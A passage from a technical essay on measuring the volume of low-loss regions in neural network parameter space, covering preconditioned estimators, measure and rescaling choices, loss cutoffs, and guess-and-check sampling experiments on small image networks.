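Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem with importance sampling, which means drawing the useful directions more often and then correcting for having done so. They multiply each random direction *u* by a matrix *P*, the preconditioner, to get a new vector *v* = *Pu*. They measure the radius *r* in the direction of *v* and divide *r*ⁿ by |*v*|ⁿ, where |*v*| is the length of *v*:

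*V* ≈ *B*ₙ × average of (*r*/|*v*|)ⁿ

The matrix must have a determinant of 1, so that it changes shapes without changing volumes. The direction of *v* then comes up exactly |*v*|ⁿ times as often as it would without the preconditioner. Dividing by |*v*|ⁿ corrects for this, so the estimator is still unbiased. In effect, it measures the region in new coordinates, and a good *P* makes the region rounder in those coordinates.

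For the 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid, the ideal *P* divides the components along the short axes by √10 and multiplies those along the long axes by √10. The region is then a ball in the new coordinates, and every direction gives exactly 10⁵⁰⁰. A weaker *P* that uses the fourth root of 10 instead typically gives 10³⁸⁰, which is still much better than the 10¹⁴⁸ typical without a preconditioner. But a *P* that stretches the short axes by mistake typically gives 10⁻³⁵⁰. No preconditioner of this kind would help with the cube, because it has no long axes.

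In a real network, the lengths of the axes are unknown, so *P* has to come from some estimate of the curvature. If the cost is quadratic, the ideal *P* is proportional to the inverse square root of the Hessian. It stretches each eigenvector by 1/√λ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. Scherlis and Belrose use 1/(√|λ| + ε) instead. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and limits how strongly the flattest directions are favored. They tried several sources for the curvature:

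- The full Hessian has 23 million entries for the digit network, which is manageable, but about 10¹⁵ for Pythia 31M.
- The diagonal of the Hessian has one entry per parameter and ignores interactions between parameters. Calculating it exactly takes as much work as calculating the full matrix, but an algorithm called HesScale gives a fast and accurate approximation.
- Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient during training. This average can stand in for the diagonal, and it takes no extra work to calculate if the optimizer's state is still available after training. Adam also keeps a running average of the gradient itself, which they tried as well.

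### Why a larger estimate is a better one

Markov's inequality makes it possible to compare preconditioners without knowing the true volume. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it is at least *K* times its average is at most 1/*K*. The volume estimate is never negative and its average is the true volume, so the chance of overestimating by at least *m* orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ. For example, the chance that an estimate is at least 100 orders of magnitude too large is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and even an error of 100 orders of magnitude would be negligible when the exponents are in the thousands or millions.

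When two preconditioners give very different answers for the same network, the larger answer is therefore almost certainly closer to the truth. For the same reason, it makes sense to try many values of ε and keep the largest estimate. Trying 1,000 settings makes an overestimate at most 1,000 times as likely, which weakens the guarantee against overestimates by only three orders of magnitude. The guarantee assumes accurate radii and a determinant of exactly 1. It covers error from sampling random directions, but not error from the 10 percent tolerance in the search for the edge.

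The rule does not hold for comparisons between different networks. A ball of radius 2 in 1,000 dimensions has a volume of 10³⁰¹ unit balls, and the basic estimator measures it exactly. With 3,000 directions, the same estimator gives about 10¹⁸¹ for the ellipsoid, whose true volume is 10⁵⁰⁰. The ball therefore appears 120 orders of magnitude larger than the ellipsoid, although it is smaller.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* acknowledges that the estimator can rank two regions wrongly, but argues that the volumes in its experiments differ by more than the errors. For two image datasets, every radius measured around networks trained on very little data was longer than any radius measured around networks trained on the full dataset. This rules out bad luck in the sampled directions, but not a mistake like the one above. The ball and the ellipsoid would pass the same test, because every radius of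 the ball is 2, while nearly all of 3,000 random radii of the ellipsoid would fall between 1.3 and 1.6.

A preconditioner can expose such a mistake, because a good one raises the estimate for the ellipsoid but can't raise the one for the ball. A ranking is therefore more credible if it stays the same with and without preconditioning. Scherlis and Belrose's comparison of a poisoned image network with an ordinary one gave the same ranking both ways, although their preconditioner may have missed long directions in either network.

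### Which preconditioner works best

Scherlis and Belrose compared the preconditioners on the digit network. For each one, they drew 3,000 directions and tuned ε to get the largest estimate. They measured the KL divergence on 773 images they hadn't used for training.

| Source of the preconditioner | Best ε | Estimated volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Smallest, about the same as with the full Hessian |
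| Full Hessian | 0.1 | Barely different from no preconditioner |
| Adam's average gradient | 0.001 | In between |
| Hessian diagonal | 0.01 | Much larger |
| HesScale | 0.01 | Much larger, close to the exact diagonal |
| Adam's average squared gradient | 0.001 | Much larger, close to the exact diagonal |

The full Hessian's failure is surprising, because the full Hessian includes the diagonal and more. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid, the full Hessian would give its exact volume from a single direction, so the failure suggests that the region is far from an ellipsoid at this cutoff. The best ε also suggests this. It was ten times larger for the full Hessian than for the diagonal, and a larger ε more tightly limits the Hessian's influence on the flattest directions.

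The slight misalignment that Scherlis and Belrose suspect doesn't explain why the diagonal succeeds. It may succeed because there are two kinds of flat direction. Some pixels are always blank in the images they used, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without changing the outputs. These directions stay flat at any distance, and each involves a single weight, so they appear as zeros on the diagonal. Other flat directions combine many weights whose effects cancel near the anchor, but may stop cancelling a short distance away. The full Hessian stretches both kinds, while the diagonal mostly stretches the first. Scherlis and Belrose didn't test this explanation.

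Adam's average squared gradient takes the least compute of the sources of curvature, works about as well as the exact diagonal, and is available for large networks. Scherlis and Belrose used it for Pythia 31M and for a version of ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million parameters. In both cases it raised the estimates to several standard deviations above most of the samples without a preconditioner, so drawing more directions could not realistically have achieved the same improvement. The exception was the outlier mentioned earlier, a sample drawn without a preconditioner from an ordinary ConvNeXt network, which was almost as high as most of the preconditioned samples.

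Adam's averages stopped helping at very large cutoffs. For Pythia this happened at about 10 nats, a thousand times the usual cutoff, and a larger ε only partly fixed it. This makes sense, because gradients near the anchor give little information about a distant edge.

### The chance of drawing Pythia 31M

Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of one chance in 10 to the power of 3.6 × 10⁸ for Pythia 31M uses their usual cutoff of 0.01 nats. They measured the divergence on 20 text passages with 10,926 tokens (words and word fragments).

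Replacing *r*ⁿ with an integral of the initialization distribution's density along the line from the anchor to the edge gives a probability instead of an ordinary volume. EleutherAI describes the distribution as a Gaussian centered at zero, not at the trained network.

Each factor of ten equals 3.32 bits, so the exponent corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter. That seems too high for the network's information content, because people routinely store language models with 16 bits per parameter, which would be enough to reproduce this model's behavior and would take only about 0.5 billion bits.

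The two numbers are consistent because large weights are unlikely under a Gaussian. A weight that is *z* standard deviations from zero adds about 0.72*z*² bits to those needed to specify it precisely, which is 0.7 bits at one standard deviation and 18 bits at five. A 16-bit number takes 16 bits whether it is large or small. If training moved many weights far from where they were likely to start, the probability of drawing the network at random would be tiny even if none of the weights had to be very precise.

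Much of the 39 bits probably reflects the weights' distance from zero, though Scherlis and Belrose don't report how much. If precision alone accounted for all 39, a typical weight would have to be correct to within a few trillionths of the spread of the initial weights. But storing a weight in the standard 16-bit format can change it by up to one part in 2,000, and language models usually work almost as well afterward.

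Underestimating the volume also inflates the number of bits, because a random draw is less likely to land in a smaller region. The region extends without limit in some directions. Pythia 31M has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each with 256 input weights that matter only when that token appears. The text sample is 10,926 tokens long, so at least 39,000 tokens in the vocabulary never appear in it. Their 10 million input weights, a third of all the parameters, can take any value without changing the divergence, so an exact calculation would assign them zero bits.

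The estimator can't cleanly separate these 10 million weights from the others. A plain random direction changes all the weights at once, so the weights that matter determine where the edge is. Adam's averages help only partly, because they come from training on far more text, where many of the missing tokens do appear. If the 10 million weights contribute their proportional share, they account for about a third of the exponent, or 120 million orders of magnitude.

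Nobody knows the true probability for Pythia 31M, and Scherlis and Belrose write that it is "still unclear how close our estimates are" to it. The documentation for their software warns of "dramatic underestimates of basin size", and its planned check by thermodynamic integration was unfinished. Markov's inequality makes the estimate a reliable lower bound on the probability, apart from small errors in locating the edge, so 39 bits per parameter is best read as an upper limit. The inequality doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability. Even for the digit network, Scherlis and Belrose could only compare their estimates with one another, and the largest may still be far too small.

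## How the reference distribution, parameterization and cutoff change the answer

The volume of a low-loss region depends on how researchers weight different parts of parameter space, which coordinates they use, which loss they measure and where they set the region's boundary. Any of these choices can change the volume by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude without changing the network's outputs, so a better estimator alone would not settle how large the region is.

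### Infinite volumes and the Gaussian measure

Ordinary volume counts every part of parameter space equally, so a single weight that never affects the loss makes a low-loss region infinitely large. In the digit network, the weights attached to always-blank pixels have this effect, and Scherlis and Belrose write that networks often have many flat directions, along which the loss doesn't change. Each measurement is still finite, because a random direction almost never lines up exactly with a flat one. But according to *Hessian and Basin volume*, a blog post on the ellipsoid formula, the median estimate rises without limit as the number of sampled directions grows.

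Measuring regions by the Gaussian initialization distribution avoids this, because the whole space has total probability 1. In *n* dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's probability lies about √*n* standard deviations from its center, which is about 69 for the digit network. A line that starts near the center and stays below the loss cutoff for 700 standard deviations therefore adds no more to the measured volume than one that stays below it for 100.

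The disadvantage is a penalty on large weights, whatever those weights do. If the region is much narrower than the Gaussian and every weight has standard deviation σ, Scherlis and Belrose's formula for description length implies roughly

ln(probability) ≈ ln(ordinary volume) − (sum of squared weights)/(2σ²) − *n* ln σ − (*n*/2) ln 2π

The last two terms are the same for all networks with the same architecture. The second term varies between networks, and its importance depends on σ, so widening the initialization can change which of two regions is larger.

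For a single weight, region B, from 3 to 5, has ten times the ordinary volume of region A, from −0.1 to 0.1. If the weight is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, it lands in A 8 percent of the time and in B 0.13 percent of the time, so A is 59 times as likely. If σ is 3, the chances are 2.7 and 11 percent, and B is four times as likely. With 100 weights that must all lie in the same interval, A is more likely by 177 orders of magnitude when σ is 1, and B is more likely by 62 when σ is 3.

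In a large network, much smaller differences are enough for the choice of σ to change which region is more probable. Suppose two networks have a million weights each, and the second has a root-mean-square weight 10 percent larger and a region 5 percent wider in every direction. If σ equals the first network's root-mean-square weight, the first region is more probable by about 24,000 orders of magnitude. If σ is doubled, the second is more probable by about 9,800 orders of magnitude. Widening the Gaussian further can't reverse the order again, because the penalty on larger weights keeps shrinking and the comparison approaches that of ordinary volumes.

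The standard deviation of the initialization also affects total volumes in real networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) drew 100 million random parameter settings for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, using standard deviations from 1 to 8. There are 2¹²⁸ possible functions of this kind. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complicated functions came up far more often than at smaller standard deviations.

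The effect on local volumes is less clear. EleutherAI varied the scale of the weights in random networks across a tenfold range, expecting larger weights to give more complicated functions and smaller local volumes. The volumes didn't follow that pattern. The same blog post mentions the option of centering the Gaussian at the anchor, as researchers do when they estimate learning coefficients. This would remove the penalty on large weights, but each network would then have its own reference measure, and the result would no longer be the chance of drawing the network at initialization.

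### Rescaling the layers

Many networks use a hidden unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling every weight and bias that feeds a ReLU doubles its output, and halving the weights that lead out of it cancels the change. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this property in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to argue that most definitions of flatness can't explain generalization.

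Dinh and colleagues' first argument concerns curvature. For the two-weight network with loss (*xy* − 1)², the Hessian's eigenvalues at a minimum add up to 2(*x*² + *y*²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings compute the same function. They proved that almost any minimum of a ReLU network has an equivalent copy whose largest eigenvalue is as large as one likes.

They also proved that the connected region below any cutoff has infinite volume around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided that neither layer's weights are all zero. All such minima are therefore equally flat by this measure. The proof starts with a small box around the minimum, inside the region. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a suitable positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α moves the box to a place where it doesn't overlap the original, without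 changing the networks' outputs. Repeating this produces infinitely many separate boxes, all connected by low-loss paths. If the two layers have equally many weights, every box has the same volume, so the total is infinite. Otherwise, rescaling can make a single box's volume arbitrarily large.

The proof doesn't apply to star domains, because they can leave out the distant boxes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, the 2025 paper with a similar title, describes a case where rescaling leaves the star domain's size unchanged. In the two-weight network, moving the anchor from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) makes the star domain ten times longer in the *x* direction, so that it spans *x* = 2.1 to *x* = 33, but its area is still 1.34 at a cutoff of 0.1.

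This is because rescaling keeps straight lines straight and low-loss points low-loss, so it maps the star domain of one anchor onto that of the other. In this example, it stretches *x* by a factor of ten and shrinks *y* by the same factor, which leaves the area unchanged.

The same reasoning shows that the result usually doesn't hold in higher dimensions, although the paper describes this as unclear. Multiplying *n*₁ parameters by α and dividing *n*₂ others by α changes volumes by a factor of α^(*n*₁ − *n*₂), as Dinh and colleagues calculated for their boxes. A network with the digit network's layer sizes has 4,160 weights and biases leading into its hidden units and 640 weights leading out. If the hidden units are ReLUs, doubling the first group and halving the second multiplies any finite star-domain volume by 2³⁵²⁰, or about 1,060 orders of magnitude.

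The result also fails for a Gaussian measure, even with two weights. If both weights are drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, they land in the star domain around (1, 1) about 4.4 percent of the time, but in the one around (10, 0.1) only about 0.026 percent of the time, or about 170 times less often. The total volume under the Gaussian avoids this problem because it includes every rescaled copy of the network.

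### Filter normalization

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) proposed a remedy called filter normalization in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*. A filter is the set of weights that produces the input of one unit, or of one group of units that share weights. They scale each filter's part of a random direction to the same length as that filter in the trained network. If a filter's weights are ten times larger, the steps along its part of the direction are ten times longer.

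They showed why this is needed with a nine-layer image network. They trained one copy with batches of 128 images and another with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution looked wider than the large-batch one. When they added a penalty on large weights during training, the small-batch solution looked sharper instead, but it did better on new images both times.

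The reversal came from the size of the weights. The network used batch normalization, which rescales each layer's output so that the overall size of the weights doesn't matter, but a step of fixed length still changes small weights proportionally more. With filter normalization, the two solutions looked much more alike, and the remaining difference matched the difference in test performance.

Applied to volumes, filter normalization means measuring each network in units of its own weights. Rescaling a layer changes the weights and the units by the same factor, so the volume stays the same in any number of dimensions. But networks with different weights have different units, so the ratio of their volumes no longer equals the ratio of their chances of being drawn at random.

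The measured volume also depends on how the steps are normalized. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* scales them by the length of a whole filter or layer. It explains that scaling by each individual weight would never move a weight of zero, so directions that change only such weights would appear flat at any distance. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) compared normalization by layer with normalization by filter on one image network, and the average step lengths were 33.13 and 21.49. The choice made little difference to how flat the plots looked, but in a network with a million parameters, lengthening the unit by the same factor of 1.54 in every direction changes a volume by 188,000 orders of magnitude.

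*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, which also used filter normalization, listed the correct definition of volume under rescaling as an open question.

### Changing the coordinates

Rescaling moves a network to another point in the same parameter space, while reparametrization describes the same network with different numbers. Suppose a network has one positive weight *w*, and its loss is low when *w* is between 0.9 and 1.1 or between 9.9 and 10.1. Both intervals have a length of 0.2. If we use the natural logarithm of *w* as the parameter, the first interval still has a length of about 0.2, but the second shrinks to about 0.02.

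Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace such inconsistencies to a metric (a rule for measuring lengths) that researchers use without stating it. The product of the Hessian's eigenvalues changes with the coordinates. Multiplying the Hessian by the inverse of the metric gives a matrix whose eigenvalues have the same product in any coordinates, provided the Hessian and the metric are both converted correctly. This holds for any metric, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

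Unlike its volume, a region's probability under an initialization distribution doesn't depend on the coordinates, as long as the distribution is converted along with them. In practice, though, someone who trains a network in new coordinates will often draw the new parameters from a new Gaussian, and this changes how likely each network is to be drawn.

### Swapping hidden units

Swapping two hidden units changes neither distances nor a setting's probability under the usual Gaussian, which has the same width for all weights in a layer. Reordered copies therefore add to the total volume without changing the local volume. Some kinds of unit allow more copies. For example, a tanh unit's output changes sign when its input does, so flipping the signs of all weights into and out of it doesn't change the network's output. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting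 Symmetry* (2023) notes that these flips combine freely with reorderings. If the digit network's 64 hidden units were tanh units, its 10⁸⁹ orderings would become about 10¹⁰⁸ copies.

Whether the copies lie in separate low-loss regions depends on the cutoff. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) constructs smooth paths between copies that pass through a point where two units have identical weights. If the cutoff is above the highest loss on such a path, both copies lie in one connected region. The star domain around either copy may still exclude the other, because the path need not be straight.

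### The cutoff

If the loss is quadratic in the parameters, the volume grows as the cutoff to the power *n*/2, where *n* is the number of parameters. For a network with 31 million parameters, reducing the cutoff tenfold therefore shrinks the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude, so a volume can't be interpreted without its cutoff.

On logarithmic axes, Scherlis and Belrose's estimates for Pythia 31M lie near a straight line with a slope of *n*/2, except at cutoffs of 10 nats or more, where the preconditioner fails. A region with such a high cutoff is hardly a neighborhood of the original network, because at 10 nats the altered network typically gives a token about 1/22,000 of the probability that the original gives it.

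For the image network ConvNeXt Atto, the slope was similar between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats, and the preconditioner failed at a lower cutoff than for Pythia. At 10⁻⁶ nats, the measured volume of the poisoned network collapsed. Scherlis and Belrose traced this to limited numerical precision, which kept the binary search from finding the edge of the region. Had they not found this cause, the collapse would have looked like strong evidence that poisoned networks have small volumes.

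The slope of *n*/2 is surprising because in singular learning theory the slope is at most *n*/2 for small cutoffs, and estimates of the learning coefficient for real networks are lower than that. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from using the KL divergence instead of the loss, or from the Gaussian, which limits the flat directions smoothly. They suggest testing the second explanation by replacing the Gaussian with a quadratic penalty in the cost function.

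A third explanation is that the estimator itself produces this slope. In a random direction, the steep axes determine where the edge is. If the cost function is quadratic along those axes, the measured radius grows as the square root of the cutoff, and raising it to the power *n* gives a slope of *n*/2 no matter how many other axes are flat. This probably happens with Pythia. About 10 million of its weights belong to tokens that never appear in the text sample, so they can't affect how the region's true probability changes with the cutoff. The other 21 million parameters allow a slope of at most about 10.5 million at small cutoffs, well below the 15 million that Scherlis and Belrose's measurements suggest. The straight line is therefore weak evidence that the region is shaped like a quadratic bowl.

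If all networks of one size had the same slope, the cutoff would cancel out of every comparison. When the slopes differ, changing the cutoff can reverse the ranking. For example, suppose two networks have one weight each, and their losses are *w*² and 100*w*⁴. At a cutoff of 0.1, the first network's region extends 0.32 on each side of zero and the second's extends 0.18. At a cutoff of 0.001, they extend 0.032 and 0.056. The ranking changes at a cutoff of 0.01, where the two regions are equally wide.

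### Loss or KL divergence

A cutoff on the total loss counts the loss the anchor already has. Suppose two networks have 235,000 parameters and the same curvature, but one has a training loss of 0.01 and the other 0.05. With a cutoff of 0.1, the loss can rise by 0.09 around the first and by 0.05 around the second. The first region is about 30,000 orders of magnitude larger, only because the first network fits the data better. With a cutoff of 0.06, it is about 82,000 orders of magnitude larger.

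A network whose loss is above the cutoff has no region. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* reports this problem for photographs of house numbers. At 60,000 training images, only two of its networks reached a low enough loss in the allotted training time, and the measured volumes were small and erratic. A cutoff on the KL divergence avoids the problem because the divergence is zero at every anchor.

The loss and the KL divergence are nearly equal where the anchor is confident and correct. If the anchor gives the right digit a probability of 100 percent, the KL divergence for that image is minus the logarithm of the altered network's probability for that digit, which is also the altered network's loss. The choice between the two measures matters more where the anchor is unsure or wrong. An altered network that corrects the anchor's mistakes has a lower loss than the anchor but a higher KL divergence.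 A language model is rarely certain of the next word, so many parameter settings could predict text equally well on average while giving different predictions from the anchor's in particular places. Those settings would count toward the loss region but not the KL region.

Scherlis and Belrose still expect KL regions to be a good stand-in for loss regions when testing the volume hypothesis, partly because the Hessians of the two costs are closely related. This relationship supports the comparison near the anchor, but is weaker evidence about the regions' edges far from it.

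The measured volume also depends on the data used. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* measured the loss on training data, while Scherlis and Belrose mostly measured the KL divergence on data that the network hadn't seen. They repeated the ConvNeXt comparison on the correctly labeled part of the training data, where the poisoned and ordinary networks behave alike, and the poisoned network again had the smaller volume. In its tests on random networks, EleutherAI saw no significant difference between uniformly distributed inputs and inputs based on the training data.

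Computing the local volume on a narrower dataset changes what it measures. In a later experiment, EleutherAI calculated a separate local volume for each data point to find unusual ones, with poor results. Each of these volumes describes how sensitive the network's output on one data point is to changes in the weights, not how much of weight space produces the network's overall behavior.

### What changes and what stays the same

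*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* tests the effect of these choices in the most detail. For networks that read handwritten digits, it found that the largest measured radius shrinks roughly as a power of the number of training images. The table lists the fitted exponents for one architecture with about 235,000 parameters. The last column gives the drop in volume that each exponent implies when the training set grows from 60 to 60,000 images.

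| Measurement | Fitted exponent | Implied drop in volume (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: cutoff 0.1, 500 directions, filter normalization | −0.18 | 129,000 |
| 50 directions | −0.19 | 133,000 |
| 5,000 passes through the training data | −0.21 | 149,000 |
| Cutoff 0.01 | −0.26 | 187,000 |
| No filter normalization | −0.09 | 61,000 |

The number of directions hardly matters, but the implied drop is three times larger with the lower cutoff than without filter normalization. The paper describes the exponents as highly sensitive to the cutoff. If every anchor had zero loss and a quadratic bowl around it, a lower cutoff would shrink all the radii by the same factor and leave the exponent unchanged. The change from −0.18 to −0.26 therefore means that the bowls aren't quadratic, or that the anchors' own losses take up different shares of the smaller cutoff. Either way, exponents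 from different setups can't be compared with each other or treated as properties of the data.

The direction of the trend depends less on these choices. Volumes still shrank with more training data when the paper used a lower cutoff or omitted filter normalization, although results varied more between runs without normalization. Digit classifiers trained on very little data also had longer radii at every cutoff the paper used. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* likewise found that volume was related to test performance at several cutoffs.

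These rankings hold because the gaps between the networks are large. When the gaps are smaller, the ranking can change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also trained small networks on the swiss roll task, which is to separate two classes of points arranged in a spiral. Their volumes differed about as much between random starting points as between training sets of different sizes. For some of these networks, changing the cutoff changed which one appeared larger. Lowering the cutoff from 0.1 to 0.01 also made the measurements noisier, because some networks had trouble reaching a loss that low.

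## Drawing random networks until one fits the training data

Guess and check draws weights from a fixed distribution until a network classifies every training example correctly. It measures the total volume of fitting networks and needs no anchor, radius or preconditioner. The share of draws that pass estimates the chance that a random network fits the data. If the distribution is uniform over a box, such as all weights between −1 and 1, that chance is also the share of the box that fitting networks fill. The average test accuracy of the networks that pass is what a training method would achieve if it picked among fitting networks strictly by volume.

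After a hundred successes, the sampling error in the share is only about 10 percent, whereas estimates around a single anchor can be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude. This method also doesn't need a loss cutoff, because a network either gets all the training examples right or it doesn't. Its drawback is that it requires many draws.

### The cost of each example

If each of *n* examples belongs to one of two classes, a random labeling matches all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and one in 4.3 billion for 32. With ten classes, the probability for 32 examples is one in 10³². Guess-and-check experiments therefore mostly use two classes and at most a few dozen examples.

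Random networks don't label at random, though. Peleg and Hein (2024) note in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that many give the same answer to every input, which can make them less likely than a random labeling to fit a very small training set. With more examples, the number of draws needed depends on how well the fitting networks generalize. Suppose the networks that fit 16 images have an average test accuracy of 82.8 percent. On average, 82.8 percent of them will also classify a 17th image correctly, so the share of draws that fit shrinks by a factor of only 1.21, compared with 2 for a random labeling.

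The method can therefore handle larger training sets when the random draws generalize well. Peleg and Hein used up to 128 training images for the easy task of telling 0s from 7s. A random labeling would match all 128 labels once in 3 × 10³⁸ attempts.

### Comparing networks with equal loss

Chiang and colleagues drew weights uniformly between −1 and 1 for LeNet, an early image network. LeNet has two convolutional layers, which apply the same weights across the whole image, and three ordinary layers. The network had to distinguish two classes from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. The training sets contained 2 to 32 images. The randomly drawn networks did much better than linear models on the digits, and about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar losses on both collections.

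Such a comparison requires normalizing the loss. Once a ReLU network classifies every training image correctly, doubling the weights of a layer lowers the loss without changing any answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before calculating the loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared test accuracy within each bin. Bins with lower loss had higher accuracy, even though every network fit the training data perfectly.

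The volume hypothesis is broader and covers all networks that fit the training data. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that SGD "would perform much much better" without the bins, because most random draws have higher losses. If SGD reaches low normalized losses that random draws seldom reach, that is a bias of SGD, and comparing within bins hides it.

For more images and more classes, they used two other methods that don't calculate gradients. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes near the best network found so far. The resulting networks generalized about as well as those trained with SGD. This suggests that good generalization doesn't require gradients, but according to the slides, it doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods move step by step from a starting point, so the final network depends on the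 path taken as well as on volume.

### A better start for gradient descent

Peleg and Hein found that the starting weights had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. They collected 2,000 LeNets trained by SGD and 2,000 drawn at random, all of which fit the same 16 images of 0s and 7s, and tested them on 2,008 other images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, test accuracy averaged 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for random draws. With the standard Kaiming initialization, which uses smaller weights for units with more inputs, SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent, while the average for random draws stayed about the same.

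The scale of a layer's weights doesn't affect the predictions of a randomly drawn ReLU network without biases. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by the same positive number multiplies every output by that number, so the largest output, which determines the predicted class, stays the largest. This isn't exact for Peleg and Hein's networks, which had some biases, but the accuracy of random draws was similar under all four initializations they tried. The argument doesn't extend to units such as tanh, whose output levels off for large inputs.

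The scale of the weights affects gradient descent because it changes the loss. With two classes, the loss for an image is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin *m* is the right class's output minus the wrong class's. The slope of this loss has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which is close to zero when the margin is large. Drawing weights between −1 and 1 instead of −0.2 and 0.2 makes them five times larger in each of LeNet's five layers, so the outputs are 3,125 times larger if we ignore biases. A margin of 0.01 then becomes 31, and the slope falls from 0.5 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. At this larger scale, gradient descent practically stops as soon as the network classifies all the training images correctly, often with a decision boundary (the border between the two classes) that passes close to some of them.

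Peleg and Hein also used SGD to further train 500 networks that guess and check had found with the Kaiming initialization. These networks already fit all 16 images, but the extra training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 percent. So the difference between the two methods comes from SGD lowering the loss further after the network fits, not from SGD first finding a fitting network in a better place. Lowering the loss further leads to networks that random draws rarely find.

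The results also counted against the claim about equal losses. Networks trained with SGD for one pass through the training data, from a standard initialization, had normalized losses comparable to those of randomly drawn networks but were more accurate on average within the same loss bin.

Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds fill only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the training data. This contradicts the strong form of the volume hypothesis, in which volume accounts for the performance of trained networks, but is compatible with a weaker form, in which volume favors good solutions. LeNet has settings that fit the training images and get the test images wrong, yet random networks that fit the training images were right on 82.8 percent of test images, against 50 percent for coin flips. Volume alone therefore accounts for about 33 of the 46 percentage points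 that separate SGD from coin flips.

### Wider and deeper networks

Whether random draws generalize better in wider networks depends on how the loss is normalized. Chiang and colleagues, who reported that they do, divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the layers' weights. Peleg and Hein consider this unsuitable for comparing networks of different widths. They instead divided by the steepest slope of the output with respect to the input image, measured over all training and test images. The result roughly indicates how far an image is from the decision boundary. Among random networks with similar values of this second loss, wider ones generalized worse.

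Because the normalization can reverse the answer, Peleg and Hein based their main results on the average accuracy of all fitting networks, without dividing them into bins. For each training-set size, they collected 100 fitting networks per method and repeated this with four different sets of images. The table gives their results for LeNet on MNIST.

| Change to the network | Parameters | Random draws: test accuracy | Random draws: chance of fitting | SGD: test accuracy |
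|---|---|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | 269 to 43,746 | About the same | About the same | Higher |
| Two to five layers | 198 to 4,753 | Lower | Lower | About the same or lower |

The pattern was similar for a network without convolutions and for a small ResNet, which has connections that skip layers. The main exception was that random LeNets improved slightly on CIFAR-10 as width increased, up to a third of full width.

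Randomly drawn networks thus generalized about equally well with 160 times as many parameters, while networks trained with SGD improved with width. Peleg and Hein attribute that improvement to SGD, which found decision boundaries farther from the images in wider networks. When they trained the narrowest network with SGD on 400 images, it still fit all of them and generalized much better, so good parameter settings existed that SGD had missed with fewer images.

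Adding depth made randomly drawn networks perform worse in every task Peleg and Hein report. SGD didn't improve with depth either, so they attribute the effect to the architecture. The deeper networks' extra parameters are unlikely to be the cause, since much larger increases from added width had no such effect. Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein interpret as a sign that they compute more complicated functions. This is weak evidence about complexity, because a stronger tendency to give every image the same label would also lower the chance of fitting. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do well with plenty of data, but guess and check can't be run on datasets of that size.

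### How much data random draws need

Theory can cover larger datasets. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that randomly drawn networks that fit the training data generalize well once the training set is large enough compared with the logarithm of 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that a random network computes the target function exactly.

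The argument has three steps:

1. A network that computes the target function fits any training set, so guess and check needs at most about 1/*p* draws on average.
2. A network with a test error above ε fits *n* random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*).
3. Among 1/*p* draws, the expected number of such bad networks that fit is therefore less than e^(−ε*n*)/*p*. This is tiny when *n* is well above ln(1/*p*)/ε.

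The full proof also has to deal with the fact that the number of draws depends on the training set. It shows that the test error is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

*n* > [ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)]/ε

To estimate *p*, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a narrow network, the teacher, computes the target function, and that each weight takes one of *Q* values, including zero. A wider network computes the same function if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the outgoing weights of the others are zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any of the *Q* values, so a huge number of wide networks match the teacher.

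For example, suppose a network has 64 inputs, 64 hidden units, one yes-or-no output and no biases, and a teacher network with eight hidden units computes the target. Copying the teacher fixes 8 × 64 incoming weights and all 64 outgoing ones, or 576 of the 4,160 weights. If each weight has four possible values, *p* is at least 4⁻⁵⁷⁶. About 8,100 examples then guarantee a test error below 10 percent with 95 percent probability. The usual bound, which counts every possible setting of the weights, would require about 57,700. Making the network ten times wider raises the requirement from 8,100 examples to only about 16,100.

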